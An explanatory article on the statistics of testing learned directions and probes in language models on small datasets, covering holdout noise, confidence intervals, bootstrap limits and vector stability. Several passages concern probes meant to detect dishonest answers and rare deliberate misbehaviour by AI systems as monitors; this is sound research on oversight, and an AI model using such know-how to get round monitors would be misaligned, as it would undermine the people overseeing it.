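# Single train/holdout splits as a test of learned directions on small datasets

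## What a learned direction is and what a holdout set tests

A learned direction is a vector that researchers fit to labelled examples of a neural network's internal states so that it points from one class of examples towards another, such as from dishonest answers to honest ones, or from incorrect solutions to correct ones. Researchers use the direction to classify new internal states, or add it to the network's states to steer its behaviour. Before relying on a direction, they usually check it with a train/holdout split. They divide the labelled examples at random, fit the direction to one part and score it on the other. When the dataset has only a few dozen examples, as it often does, the score depends partly on how they happened to be split.

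### From activations to a direction

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers that the next layer computes with. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, that vector has 2,048 entries. Since a text has many tokens, researchers reduce its activations at a layer to one vector, for instance by taking the last token's activation or averaging over all tokens. Each text is then a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

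Work on learned directions assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line through this space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which earlier researchers found such lines. Most of the thesis is about cases where the assumption fails. Steering along a direction often shifts behaviour on average, but on some prompts it has no effect or shifts behaviour the wrong way.

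The simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means. Write h for the activation of one example, and average h separately over the positive and the negative examples:

d = mean(h over positives) − mean(h over negatives)

The score of a new example is its projection onto d, that is, d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … over all the entries (dividing by the length of d changes only the scale). A high score is treated as evidence for the positive class. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses this formula to separate attempts that passed from attempts that failed. When the examples come in matched pairs, as in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), researchers average the differences within pairs, which gives the same vector.

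A linear probe gets its direction by training. It is a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant b, and it converts the weighted sum into a probability that the example is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability of the true label), so that the probe gives the true labels high probability. This is logistic regression, and the weight vector w is the learned direction. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built directions both ways from the activations of a small model that searches for solutions to number puzzles. They point out that different methods need not recover the same vector in a space with so many dimensions.

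The methods can give different directions even in two dimensions. If the positive examples are at (2, 0), (5, 3) and (8, 6), and the negative ones are at (0, 1), (3, 4) and (6, 7), the class means are (5, 3) and (3, 4). The difference of means is then d = (2, −1).

| Example | Class | Score along d = (2, −1) | Score along w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | positive | 4 | 2 |
| (5, 3) | positive | 7 | 2 |
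| (8, 6) | positive | 10 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | negative | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | negative | 2 | −1 |
| (6, 7) | negative | 5 | −1 |

Along d, the positive example at (2, 0) scores lower than the negative one at (6, 7), because both classes stretch along the same diagonal and d partly follows it. Fitting logistic regression to these six points, with no penalty on large weights, moves the direction towards (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the diagonal and separates the classes completely.

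### Scoring a direction

Accuracy is the share of examples that a direction classifies correctly, and it requires a cut-off. The class averages along d are 7 and 2, so a natural cut-off is their midpoint, 4.5, which classifies four of the six examples correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The six examples make nine positive–negative pairs, and d orders eight of them correctly, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

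Scores on the examples used to fit a direction overstate how well it classifies new ones. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, some weight vector will separate the classes perfectly whatever the labels are, except in unusual cases such as duplicate points. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports two probes that both reached an AUROC of 1.00 on their training data but differed widely on test data. One, trained on a Mistral model's activations for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, scored 0.57 on test data. The other, for the science questions of the ARC benchmark, scored 0.86.

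Researchers therefore set aside some examples, the holdout set, before fitting and use them only for scoring. The remaining examples are the training set, and the two sets together make up the pool. A researcher who also has to make other choices, such as a cut-off or the layer to read from, needs a third set for making them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, calls this third set validation data and reserves the final test set for scoring the frozen result.

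A holdout score often comes with a confidence interval or a p-value. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the test score of 0.57 ran from 0.37 to 0.79, so the test data were compatible with either a useless probe or a fairly good one.

A p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if there is nothing to find. Suppose a direction classifies 8 of 10 held-out examples correctly. Tossing a fair coin for each example would get 8 or more right with probability 56/1,024, so the p-value is about 0.055. This differs from the probability that the direction is worthless, which also depends on how plausible the direction was beforehand.

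### The vector and the procedure that fitted it

People read two different things into a holdout score, and on small datasets the difference matters a good deal.

The *score of a fixed direction* is how well one particular vector would do on unlimited new examples from the same source. A team about to install the vector as a monitor wants to know this score. The *score of the procedure* is how well the fitting method does on average, over all the training sets of a given size that the researcher might have drawn. Claims that linear probes beat difference of means at 30 examples, or that 30 examples are enough to find a direction for honesty in some model, are about the procedure. In symbols, let T be a training set of n examples, v(T) the vector fitted to it, and S(v) the score of v on unlimited new examples. The score of the fixed direction is then S(v(T)) for the training set the researcher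 has, and the score of the procedure is the average of S(v(T)) over every possible T of size n.

A single split directly tests the fixed direction. The held-out examples had no part in making the vector, so the chance in the score comes from which examples happened to be available for scoring. The score is also an unbiased estimate of how well vectors from the same procedure do on average. That estimate is noisy because it relies on one training set, and another would have produced another vector, possibly one pointing in a rather different direction. One score also cannot show how much the vectors differ. *Model validation in machine learning* notes that, in general, a new random split changes both the fitted model and the cases used to assess it.

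Some researchers plan from the start to test the procedure that produces a direction. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked how few examples of a behaviour a probe needs to detect it. One good vector could not have shown this, so for their two main models they trained each probe under 10 random seeds, each of which reshuffled the dataset splits.

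The two scores are most easily confused when a direction is refitted. Suppose a researcher scores a direction on the holdout set, then fits it again on the whole pool before using it. The extra data will probably produce a better vector, but the holdout score was measured on the earlier one, and the examples that could have tested the new vector are now training data. *Model validation in machine learning* also warns that a model refitted on combined training and validation data has not been independently assessed unless there is a further untouched test set. The researcher can still use the holdout score to estimate how well the fitting procedure performs, but that estimate comes from a single split.

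### How many examples such studies use

A ratio such as 80/20 leaves out the absolute numbers, which matter here. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty, and compared the directions of their weight vectors. Each concept had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with 32 pairs used for training and 8 for testing. Each probe therefore had 2,049 adjustable numbers, and was trained on 64 sentences and tested on 16.

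Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions that go wrong because a language model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,294 integrals and collected 43 such errors. They used a discovery batch of 22, along with correct solutions, to choose the layers and the direction, and held out the other 21. In 14 of the held-out cases the model had wrongly written a minus, and subtracting the direction flipped the sign in 13 of them. The abstract presents this result first among its causal evidence.

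Other recent work uses datasets of similar size. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 contrast pairs per behaviour, and *Persona Matters* (2026) derives its directions for character traits from 20 questions, which the model answers under opposed instructions. Nwadike and colleagues had far more data, with 115,367 reasoning traces, 16,114 of them in the test split. However, they had trained the model themselves on an arithmetic game in which exact rules determine whether each intermediate state can still reach the target, and few behaviours of interest are as easy to label.

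One reason these datasets are small is that somebody has to write the examples. A contrast pair consists of two texts that should differ in the concept and as little as possible in anything else. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about the quarter's results with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. Those two requests also differ in audience and medium, which shows how hard it is to change only the concept. Language models can help write more pairs. Reblitz-Richardson had one expand hand-written seeds into 1,200 candidate pairs, but only 240, or 40 per concept, remained after automated checks on length, similarity and duplicates and a further filter for quality.

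Datasets of rare behaviours are limited for a different reason, because writing more examples does not produce more genuine cases. The better a model is at a task, the more problems it takes to collect its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues needed 4,050 determinant problems to get 218 sign errors from Gemma-3-27B, but only 675 to get 206 from Qwen-2.5-72B. The shortage could be far worse for deliberate misbehaviour by an AI system. Tyagi and Heimersheim prepare for a situation with thousands of ordinary examples and a handful of bad ones, and part of their spam-detection experiment trains on 1 to 10 positive examples and 1,750 negative ones. They used no validation set for their main results because someone in that situation could not spare the positive examples.

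Filtering then improves the examples but leaves fewer of them. A probe for dishonesty should not respond to a simple lack of knowledge, so Tyagi and Heimersheim keep only cases in which the model can give the right answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind a model's giving in when a user objects. They compared activations only within questions on which the model had sometimes given in and sometimes kept its answer, which left 48 questions for one model and 40 for the other.

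### A pool of 40 examples

An imaginary case of typical size makes the arithmetic concrete. A researcher has 40 answers from a language model, 20 honest and 20 dishonest, and for each answer one activation vector of 2,048 entries from a layer chosen in advance. The answers respond to 40 unrelated prompts, so no near-copy of a training example can slip into the holdout set. (Where examples do come in groups, the whole group has to stay on one side, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* arranges in its follow-up experiments for attempts at the same problem.)

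The researcher holds out 5 randomly chosen examples from each class. The researcher then computes the direction as the difference between the class means of the remaining 30 examples, 15 per class, and sets the cut-off halfway between those means along that direction. Finally, the researcher scores the 10 held-out examples. Each example changes accuracy by 0.1, so accuracy can take only eleven values. AUROC is slightly finer because the 5 positives and 5 negatives form 25 pairs, each worth 0.04.

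There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 examples out of 20. For a dataset of 40 answers, 20 in each of two classes, choosing 5 from each class gives about 240 million possible splits. A single holdout score comes from one of these splits.

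## The chance error in a score from a few held-out examples

The 240 million possible splits of the 40-answer pool would not all give the same score, because each split fits a slightly different direction and tests it on different examples. The choice of test examples alone can change the score a lot, and its effect is easier to calculate than the effect of changing the direction. Suppose the researcher fits one direction and keeps it fixed, and the 10 held-out answers are a random sample from the same source as all future answers.

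### Accuracy as a series of coin tosses

Let p be the direction's true accuracy, the share of unlimited new examples that it would classify correctly. Each held-out example is then like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Count a correct classification as 1 and an error as 0. One toss averages p, and its square also averages p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent tosses add up, so the number of correct classifications out of m has variance mp(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by m, which divides the variance by m². The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore

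√(p(1 − p)/m)

If a direction has a true accuracy of p = 0.7 and is tested on m = 10 held-out examples, the standard error of its score is 0.145. The most likely result is 7 right out of 10, but it occurs only 27% of the time. The direction gets 9 or 10 right 15% of the time, and 5 or fewer right another 15%. A researcher would probably report the direction as strong after a score of 0.9 and drop it after a score of 0.5, even though the vector is the same.

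Because m is under a square root, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many held-out examples. With 100 held-out examples, the standard deviation is 0.046. For the score to fall within 0.1 of a true accuracy of 0.7 about 95% of the time, the researcher would need about 81 held-out examples, twice the whole pool.

A worthless direction can also score well by luck. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, guessing gets at least 8 out of 10 right 5.5% of the time. The chance of reaching an accuracy of 0.8 or better by guessing is 19% with only 5 held-out examples and 0.6% with 20.

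The formula slightly overstates the noise when the researcher fixes how many examples to hold out from each class. Suppose a direction classifies 90% of positives and 50% of negatives correctly, so its accuracy on balanced data is 0.7. With 5 positives and 5 negatives held out, the standard deviation of its score is 0.13, while the formula gives 0.145.

A more serious mistake is to overcount m, which should be the number of independent examples. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the case of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 examples if the classifier has to work on new people. A researcher testing a direction might likewise score 20 tokens from each of 10 answers. With m = 200, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.032. If the tokens of one answer tend to be right or wrong together, the true standard deviation is much closer to 0.145, which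 the formula gives for m = 10.

### The same calculation for AUROC

AUROC changes in finer steps than accuracy, but it is less precise than this makes it look because the 25 pairs of held-out examples overlap. One positive example that scores low by chance can put five pairs in the wrong order.

Suppose that the direction carries no information, so that every ordering of the ten scores is equally likely, and ignore ties. Let n₁ be the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. Each pair of a positive and a negative counts as 1 if the positive scores higher and 0 otherwise. Both values have probability 1/2, so the variance for each pair is 1/4. Two pairs with no example in common are independent, so both count as 1 with probability 1/4. Two pairs that share a positive both count as 1 only if that positive has the highest of the three scores, which has probability 1/3. The difference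 of 1/12 is the covariance between the two overlapping pairs, which increases the variance of the total. Pairs that share a negative have the same covariance.

Each pair shares its positive with n₀ − 1 other pairs and its negative with n₁ − 1 others. The variance of the number of correct pairs is therefore

n₁n₀ × [1/4 + (n₁ + n₀ − 2)/12] = n₁n₀(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/12

AUROC is that number divided by n₁n₀, so its standard deviation under chance is

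√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀))

With five positive and five negative held-out examples, the AUROC of a direction that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.19. It would be 0.10 if the 25 positive-negative pairs were independent. The accuracy of such a direction on the same ten examples has a standard deviation of 0.16, so AUROC is no less noisy here, even though it moves in finer steps.

With 5 positives and 5 negatives held out, a direction scores an AUROC of 1.0 only if it ranks every positive above every negative. A useless direction is equally likely to produce any of the 252 possible arrangements of positives and negatives, so it scores 1.0 once in 252 times. With 3 positives and 3 negatives, it does so once in 20, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.05. Imperfect scores are much easier to get by luck. With 5 and 5, a useless direction reaches 0.80 or more in 19 of the 252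 arrangements, or 7.5% of the time.

| Held-out examples, half from each class | Standard deviation of accuracy if the true value is 0.7 | Standard deviation of AUROC under chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.06 |

When a direction separates the classes, the probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 in the derivation change to values that depend on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of the same width and the true AUROC is 0.8, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC is about 0.15 with five held-out examples from each class.

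### Intervals for one holdout set

The usual 95% interval takes the observed accuracy, a, and goes 1.96 standard deviations either way:

a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/m)

The 95% normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). It also uses the observed accuracy in place of the true one when computing the standard deviation. Both approximations are unreliable with ten examples. For 8 right out of 10, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although no accuracy can exceed 1. For 10 out of 10, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1.00, although ten correct results can't prove that the direction is always right.

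The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but computes the standard deviation from each candidate for the true accuracy. It contains every p for which the observed accuracy lies within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/m) of p. Writing z for 1.96 and solving for the two end points gives

[a + z²/(2m) ± z√(a(1 − a)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval doesn't use the bell curve. It contains every accuracy p that a two-sided binomial test would not reject given the result. For a score of 10 out of 10, its lower end is 0.69, because a direction with that accuracy gets all ten right 2.5% of the time.

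A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally plausible, then after s correct classifications out of m, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + m − s. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it. People often mistakenly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

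| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 13 of 14 | 0.79 to 1.06 | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.98 |

The last row applies to the held-out result of Agarwal and colleagues, who flipped a wrong minus sign in 13 of 14 cases. The direction very probably has a real effect, but the true success rate could be closer to two in three than to nine in ten.

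For any given true accuracy p, we can calculate how often each kind of interval contains p. With p = 0.7 and m = 10, the normal interval misses p when the direction gets 3 or fewer examples right, or 9 or 10, so a nominal 95% interval contains p only 84% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain p 92% of the time, and the exact interval 99%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, made this comparison over a wide range of accuracies, with language-model benchmarks in mind. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests of each at four sizes, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, and even with 100 questions the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.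 The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian intervals, since their prior matched the distribution from which the true accuracies were drawn. In further simulations where the two did not match, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

These failures also occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed normal intervals for models tested on 20 tool-use questions and on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. Some intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for accuracy, which both take only a few lines of code.

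Some researchers who steer models already report Wilson intervals. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a language model's failures to recognise patients in need of urgent care by changing its activations. One of their methods corrected none of 79 such failures. A normal-approximation interval for the success rate would have contained only zero, but the Wilson interval they report extends to 4.6%, so the method might still correct a small share of failures.

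Comparing two directions on a small holdout set is harder than scoring one. Suppose a linear probe gets 9 of 10 examples right and the difference of means gets 7 right, all among those 9. The two directions then disagree on only 2 examples. If they were equally good, the probe would be right on both with probability 1/4, so the 0.2 gap in accuracy is hardly evidence that the probe is better. Bowyer and colleagues found that testing two models on the same questions can make the comparison more precise, but that for small sets only the Bayesian intervals contained the true difference as often as they should.

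### Why the bootstrap breaks down

Researchers often use the bootstrap for AUROC, because AUROC is not an average of independent tosses and so the Wilson formula does not apply. They draw m examples from the holdout set with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all, and recompute the score. After a thousand or more such resamples, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. This method treats the holdout set as a stand-in for the whole source, and ten examples are too few to represent it well. A resample of ten contains, on average, only 6.5 different examples.

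A bootstrap interval has no width when the held-out score is perfect. If the direction classifies all ten examples correctly, it also classifies every resample correctly. If it ranks all five positives above all five negatives, it does so in every resample that contains both classes, so the interval for AUROC runs from 1.00 to 1.00. A useless direction would produce that ranking by chance once in 252 times. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets, bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals for accuracy both contained the true value too rarely.

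A resample can also miss one class entirely, which leaves AUROC undefined because there are no positive–negative pairs to compare. This happens in about 1 in 512 resamples with 5 positives and 5 negatives, but in 35% of resamples with 1 positive and 9 negatives. Resampling positives and negatives separately avoids the undefined scores. With a single positive, however, every resample contains that same example, so the interval doesn't reflect how the score would vary if a different positive had been held out. If the whole holdout set belongs to one class, AUROC is undefined even before resampling.

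*Intention Collapse* reports bootstrap intervals for probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct. It covers 18 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, each with 200 questions, 40 of them held out for testing. The AUROC was at least 0.95 on training data in all 18 cases, but ranged from 0.46 to 0.86 on test data. The paper gives intervals for 17 of the test scores, and 11 of those intervals include 0.5.

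The interval for the Mistral probe on school mathematics, 0.37 to 0.79, is wide because Mistral answered only 11% of the 200 problems correctly under that prompt. A test set of 40 with the same share would contain about 4 correct answers. With 4 positives and 36 negatives, scores from useless probes would have a standard deviation of 0.15 and mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.8. The reported interval extends only about 0.2 either way, so it may be too narrow.

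When asked for a direct answer, Mistral got only 6.5% of questions right on AQUA-RAT, a benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics problems. The probe's test score of 0.74 has no confidence interval because some resamples contained only one class.

Forty test examples can be enough when the effect is large and neither class is rare, as with the Mistral probe for science questions. The model had answered 68% of those questions correctly, so the test set would contain about 27 positives and 13 negatives. The standard deviation of a chance-level score is then 0.10, and the probe's score of 0.86 is more than three standard deviations above 0.5.

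### Earlier measurements from brain imaging

Neuroscientists who classify brain scans ran into the same problem in the 2010s. Their datasets, like those used for learned directions, have few examples and many measurements for each one.

A 2014 Kaggle contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans had 341 teams and data on 144 people. The organisers gave the teams 86 cases for training, used 30 for a public score and kept 28 for the private score that decided the winner. The winning model, which Solin and Särkkä (2014) describe in *MLSP 2014 Schizophrenia Classification Challenge*, had a public AUROC of 0.705 and a private AUROC of 0.928. The public score had discouraged them from tuning the model further. In *The 10th Annual MLSP Competition*, they attribute the gap to the small test set.

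The arithmetic largely supports them. If the true AUROC was about 0.8 and the classes were of similar size, each score had a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the difference between the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The gap of 0.22 is twice that, which is unusual for any one model. But this model had the highest private score, so luck with those 28 people probably helped it win.

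Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared the public and private scores of the contest's entries and found differences on the order of 15 percentage points. He calls the scores accuracies, but the contest used AUROC. He suggests halving the difference to get the error of a single score. But if the two test sets are independent and similar in size, the difference has twice the variance of a single score, so it should be divided by √2, which gives about 11 points.

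Varoquaux also measured the error of cross-validation, in which researchers split the same data repeatedly and average the test scores. He simulated datasets on which a linear classifier had a true accuracy of about 75%, cross-validated the classifier, and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. From these simulations and real brain scans, he estimates that about 90% of the errors fall within roughly ±15 percentage points with 30 examples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000.

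For 100 examples, the coin-toss calculation gives bounds of only 7 points. Varoquaux calls this the best case, because it assumes that the examples are independent and that training adds no variation. It also assumes that all 100 examples contribute to the score, but a single 80/20 split scores only 20, which widens the bounds to about 15 points.

To find out how much of the error came from training, Varoquaux repeated the simulation with a classifier that needed no training. He knew how he had generated the data, so he could work out the best possible classifier directly and keep it fixed. Its errors were very similar to those of the trained classifier, so most of the error came from which examples happened to be available for scoring. But cross-validation averages over many fitted classifiers, and the score from a single split depends on just one.

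## How the fitted direction changes with the training set

The coin-toss calculation kept the direction fixed and changed only the test examples. Resplitting the data also changes the training examples, so the researcher fits a different direction each time. On small datasets, these directions can differ a great deal and still get similar scores.

### How close the difference of means comes to the true direction

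Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B, two random directions have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03 95% of the time.

Let δ be the vector from one class's true mean to the other's, and let D be its length. Suppose that in both classes, activations scatter around their class mean independently in each of d dimensions, with the same standard deviation s. With n training examples per class, each class's average differs from its true mean by a random error with variance s²/n in each dimension. The fitted vector is the difference between the two averages, v = δ + e. The variances of the two errors add, so e has variance 2s²/n in each dimension.

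The error is small in any one dimension, but there are d dimensions, and its expected squared length is 2s²d/n. A random error in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of v is then about D² + 2s²d/n, while the part of v that lies along δ has length of about D. The cosine is the ratio of the two lengths:

cos(v, δ) ≈ D / √(D² + 2s²d/n)

With d = 4,096, s = 1, D = 10 and n = 15, the number of training examples per class in the 40-answer pool, the error has a squared length of 546 and the true difference has a squared length of 100. The cosine between the fitted and true directions is therefore 10/√646, or 0.39, which corresponds to an angle of 67 degrees.

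The fitted vector v still classifies very well. Projecting the activations onto v shrinks the distance between the class means from 10 to 3.9, but the noise along v has a standard deviation of 1, as in every direction. A cut-off halfway between the classes lies 1.97 standard deviations from each mean, so about 97.5% of new examples fall on the correct side. The true direction would make only about three errors in ten million examples, but ten held-out examples are too few to show the difference, because the fitted vector classifies all ten correctly more than three times in four. A high holdout score therefore doesn't show that the researcher has recovered the true direction.

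| Training examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Expected accuracy with an ideal cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 88.5% |
| 15 | 0.39 | 97.5% |
| 50 | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| 350 | 0.90 | over 99.99% |

Accuracy is almost at its maximum when the cosine is still 0.6, so accuracy is a poor measure of the angle that remains between the two directions.

If two researchers each collected their own 15 examples per class, their vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.15, but the vectors' true accuracies would typically differ by less than one percentage point. Testing on ten examples adds a standard deviation of about 5 points to each score. In this example, the vector changes a lot with the training set, while the score varies mostly because of the test examples, which fits Varoquaux's simulation results.

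Steering results can also hide differences between vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* compares the difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Across five traits and two models, the cosines between the two vectors ran from −0.54 to +0.32, but their effects on the models' outputs never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The theoretical explanation is that some directions have largely no effect on later layers, so adding one to a vector barely changes the vector's effect. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theory, however. The two sentiment vectors for Llama, with a cosine of −0.54, were more than 120 degrees apart, and the outputs would also have been similar if neither vector had changed them much.

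### When the noise is unequal

Real activations are much noisier in some directions than in others. The cosine formula still holds approximately if the total variance over all dimensions replaces s²d, but the accuracy calculation is harder to adapt.

Suppose the total variance stays about the same, but nearly all of it lies in 41 directions with a variance of 100 each, all perpendicular to δ. The cosine is still about 0.39, but the errors in v now lie in the same 41 directions as the noise in new examples. Along v, that noise has a standard deviation of 9.2 instead of 1, while the class means are still 3.9 apart. Expected accuracy falls from 97.5% to about 58%, although the true direction would separate the classes almost perfectly. The cosine also varies more from one training set to the next, because errors in 41 directions average out less than errors in 4,096.

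So a cosine of 0.39 can go with an excellent classifier or a nearly useless one, depending on where the noise is.

Unequal noise also makes it less clear which direction a researcher should try to recover. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical alternative to the difference of means, multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to noisy directions. As Braun explains, the two methods agree when both classes have the same noise and it is equal in all directions. Otherwise, discriminant analysis often finds a direction that separates the classes better, even if the researcher knows both class means exactly. But a covariance matrix estimated from 30 examples in 4,096 dimensions isn't invertible, so a researcher with a small pool would have to assume a lot about the noise before using the method.

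### Why resplits make a direction look stable

One way to check a direction's stability is to resplit the pool many times, fit a vector to each training set, and compute the cosines between the vectors. These cosines are higher than they would be for independently drawn training sets, because the sets share examples.

In the pool of 40, each training set contains 15 of the 20 examples in each class. Any example in one training set therefore has a 75% chance of being in another. Shared examples bring the same noise into both vectors, so the errors of the two vectors point partly the same way. With the numbers above, the expected product of the two errors is 75% of 546, or about 410. The expected cosine between two resplits is then

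(100 + 410) / (100 + 546) ≈ 0.79

For two separate samples of the same size, the errors are unrelated, so the cosine is 100/646, or 0.15. A fresh set of 30 answers would therefore give a nearly perpendicular direction, although a researcher who saw a cosine of 0.79 might well conclude that the method had found a stable one.

The comparison is starker if the classes don't differ at all. Setting D = 0 leaves 410/546, so resplits of pure noise still have an average cosine of 0.75. Let f be the share of the pool that goes into training, c the cosine between separate samples and r the cosine between resplits. The same reasoning gives

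r ≈ f + (1 − f)c

The useful baseline for an 80/20 split is therefore 0.8, not 0. Rearranging the formula gives a rough estimate of c, but at f = 0.75 this multiplies any error in the measured cosine by four. The researcher could instead split the pool into two halves and fit a vector to each. This removes the overlap but leaves only 10 examples per class for each vector, which lowers the expected cosine to 0.11 in this example.

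Braun measured how quickly real steering vectors stabilize as the training set grows. He used layer 13 activations from Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. He then drew 25 random subsets of each size from 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 in his other experiments.

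The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the overlap raises these cosines too. The effect is smaller than in the pool of 40 because each subset is a smaller share of the whole. Pure noise would give a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, with 100 pairs and 0.55 with 150. If we correct for the overlap with the same noise model, a measured cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87 with the true difference of means, and 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93, so Braun's conclusion still holds.

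This is less reassuring for smaller datasets. By the same formula, a vector fitted to 15 pairs from a dataset that only just reached those averages would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the true difference. The datasets also differed a lot. Braun repeated the experiment with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs and found that the vectors settled fastest for the behaviours that steering could change most. In those datasets, the directions from individual pairs were more similar, so there was less noise to average out.

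A vector can also encode something other than the intended concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets, most with 1,000 examples, and used 40% of each to compute the vector. They randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was option A or option B, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Even so, the effect of steering often depended on that letter, and for several datasets steering moved almost half the inputs the wrong way. Braun used the same Llama model and layer, and many questions from the same collection, so most of Tan and colleagues' vectors, computed from about 400 examples each, were probably quite stable by his measure. Small training sets are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

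### When the random seed changes the direction

A difference of means depends only on the training examples, but a linear probe can also depend on the random seed used in training. One researcher trained probes for refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, on about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity. Different seeds produced distinct directions, with lower cosine similarities than the researcher had expected. The researcher suspected that the small, narrow dataset was the cause, because probes might overfit it or get stuck in different local minima, and proposed collecting a larger, more varied one.

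The random seed can affect a logistic regression probe when there are more dimensions than examples, even though the training loss is convex and local minima can't be the cause. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 120 activations span a subspace of at most 120 dimensions. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only within that subspace, so the final vector keeps its random initial weights in the remaining dimensions. These weights have no effect on the training examples but do affect new examples, whose activations extend into those dimensions, so two probes can agree on every training example and disagree on new ones. Starting from zero weights largely avoids the problem, as does a penalty on large weights if training runs to convergence.

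### What the holdout set gains, the training set loses

The pool is fixed once collected, so every example in the holdout set is missing from the training set. If a pool of 40 contains six very short answers and five of them land in the holdout set, only one remains for fitting the direction. Averages are also linked. With 30 training examples and 10 held-out ones, if the training average of any quantity is 1 unit above the pool's average, the holdout average must be 3 units below it.

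This coupling can push a score far below chance. For example, a classifier might ignore the activations and always predict whichever class is more common in its training set. Suppose it is tested on the pool of 20 honest and 20 dishonest answers by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each answer in turn and trains on the rest. Holding out an honest answer leaves 19 honest and 20 dishonest ones, so the classifier wrongly predicts "dishonest". It makes the opposite error whenever a dishonest answer is held out. Its accuracy is therefore 0%, although it would get 50% on new examples from a balanced source.

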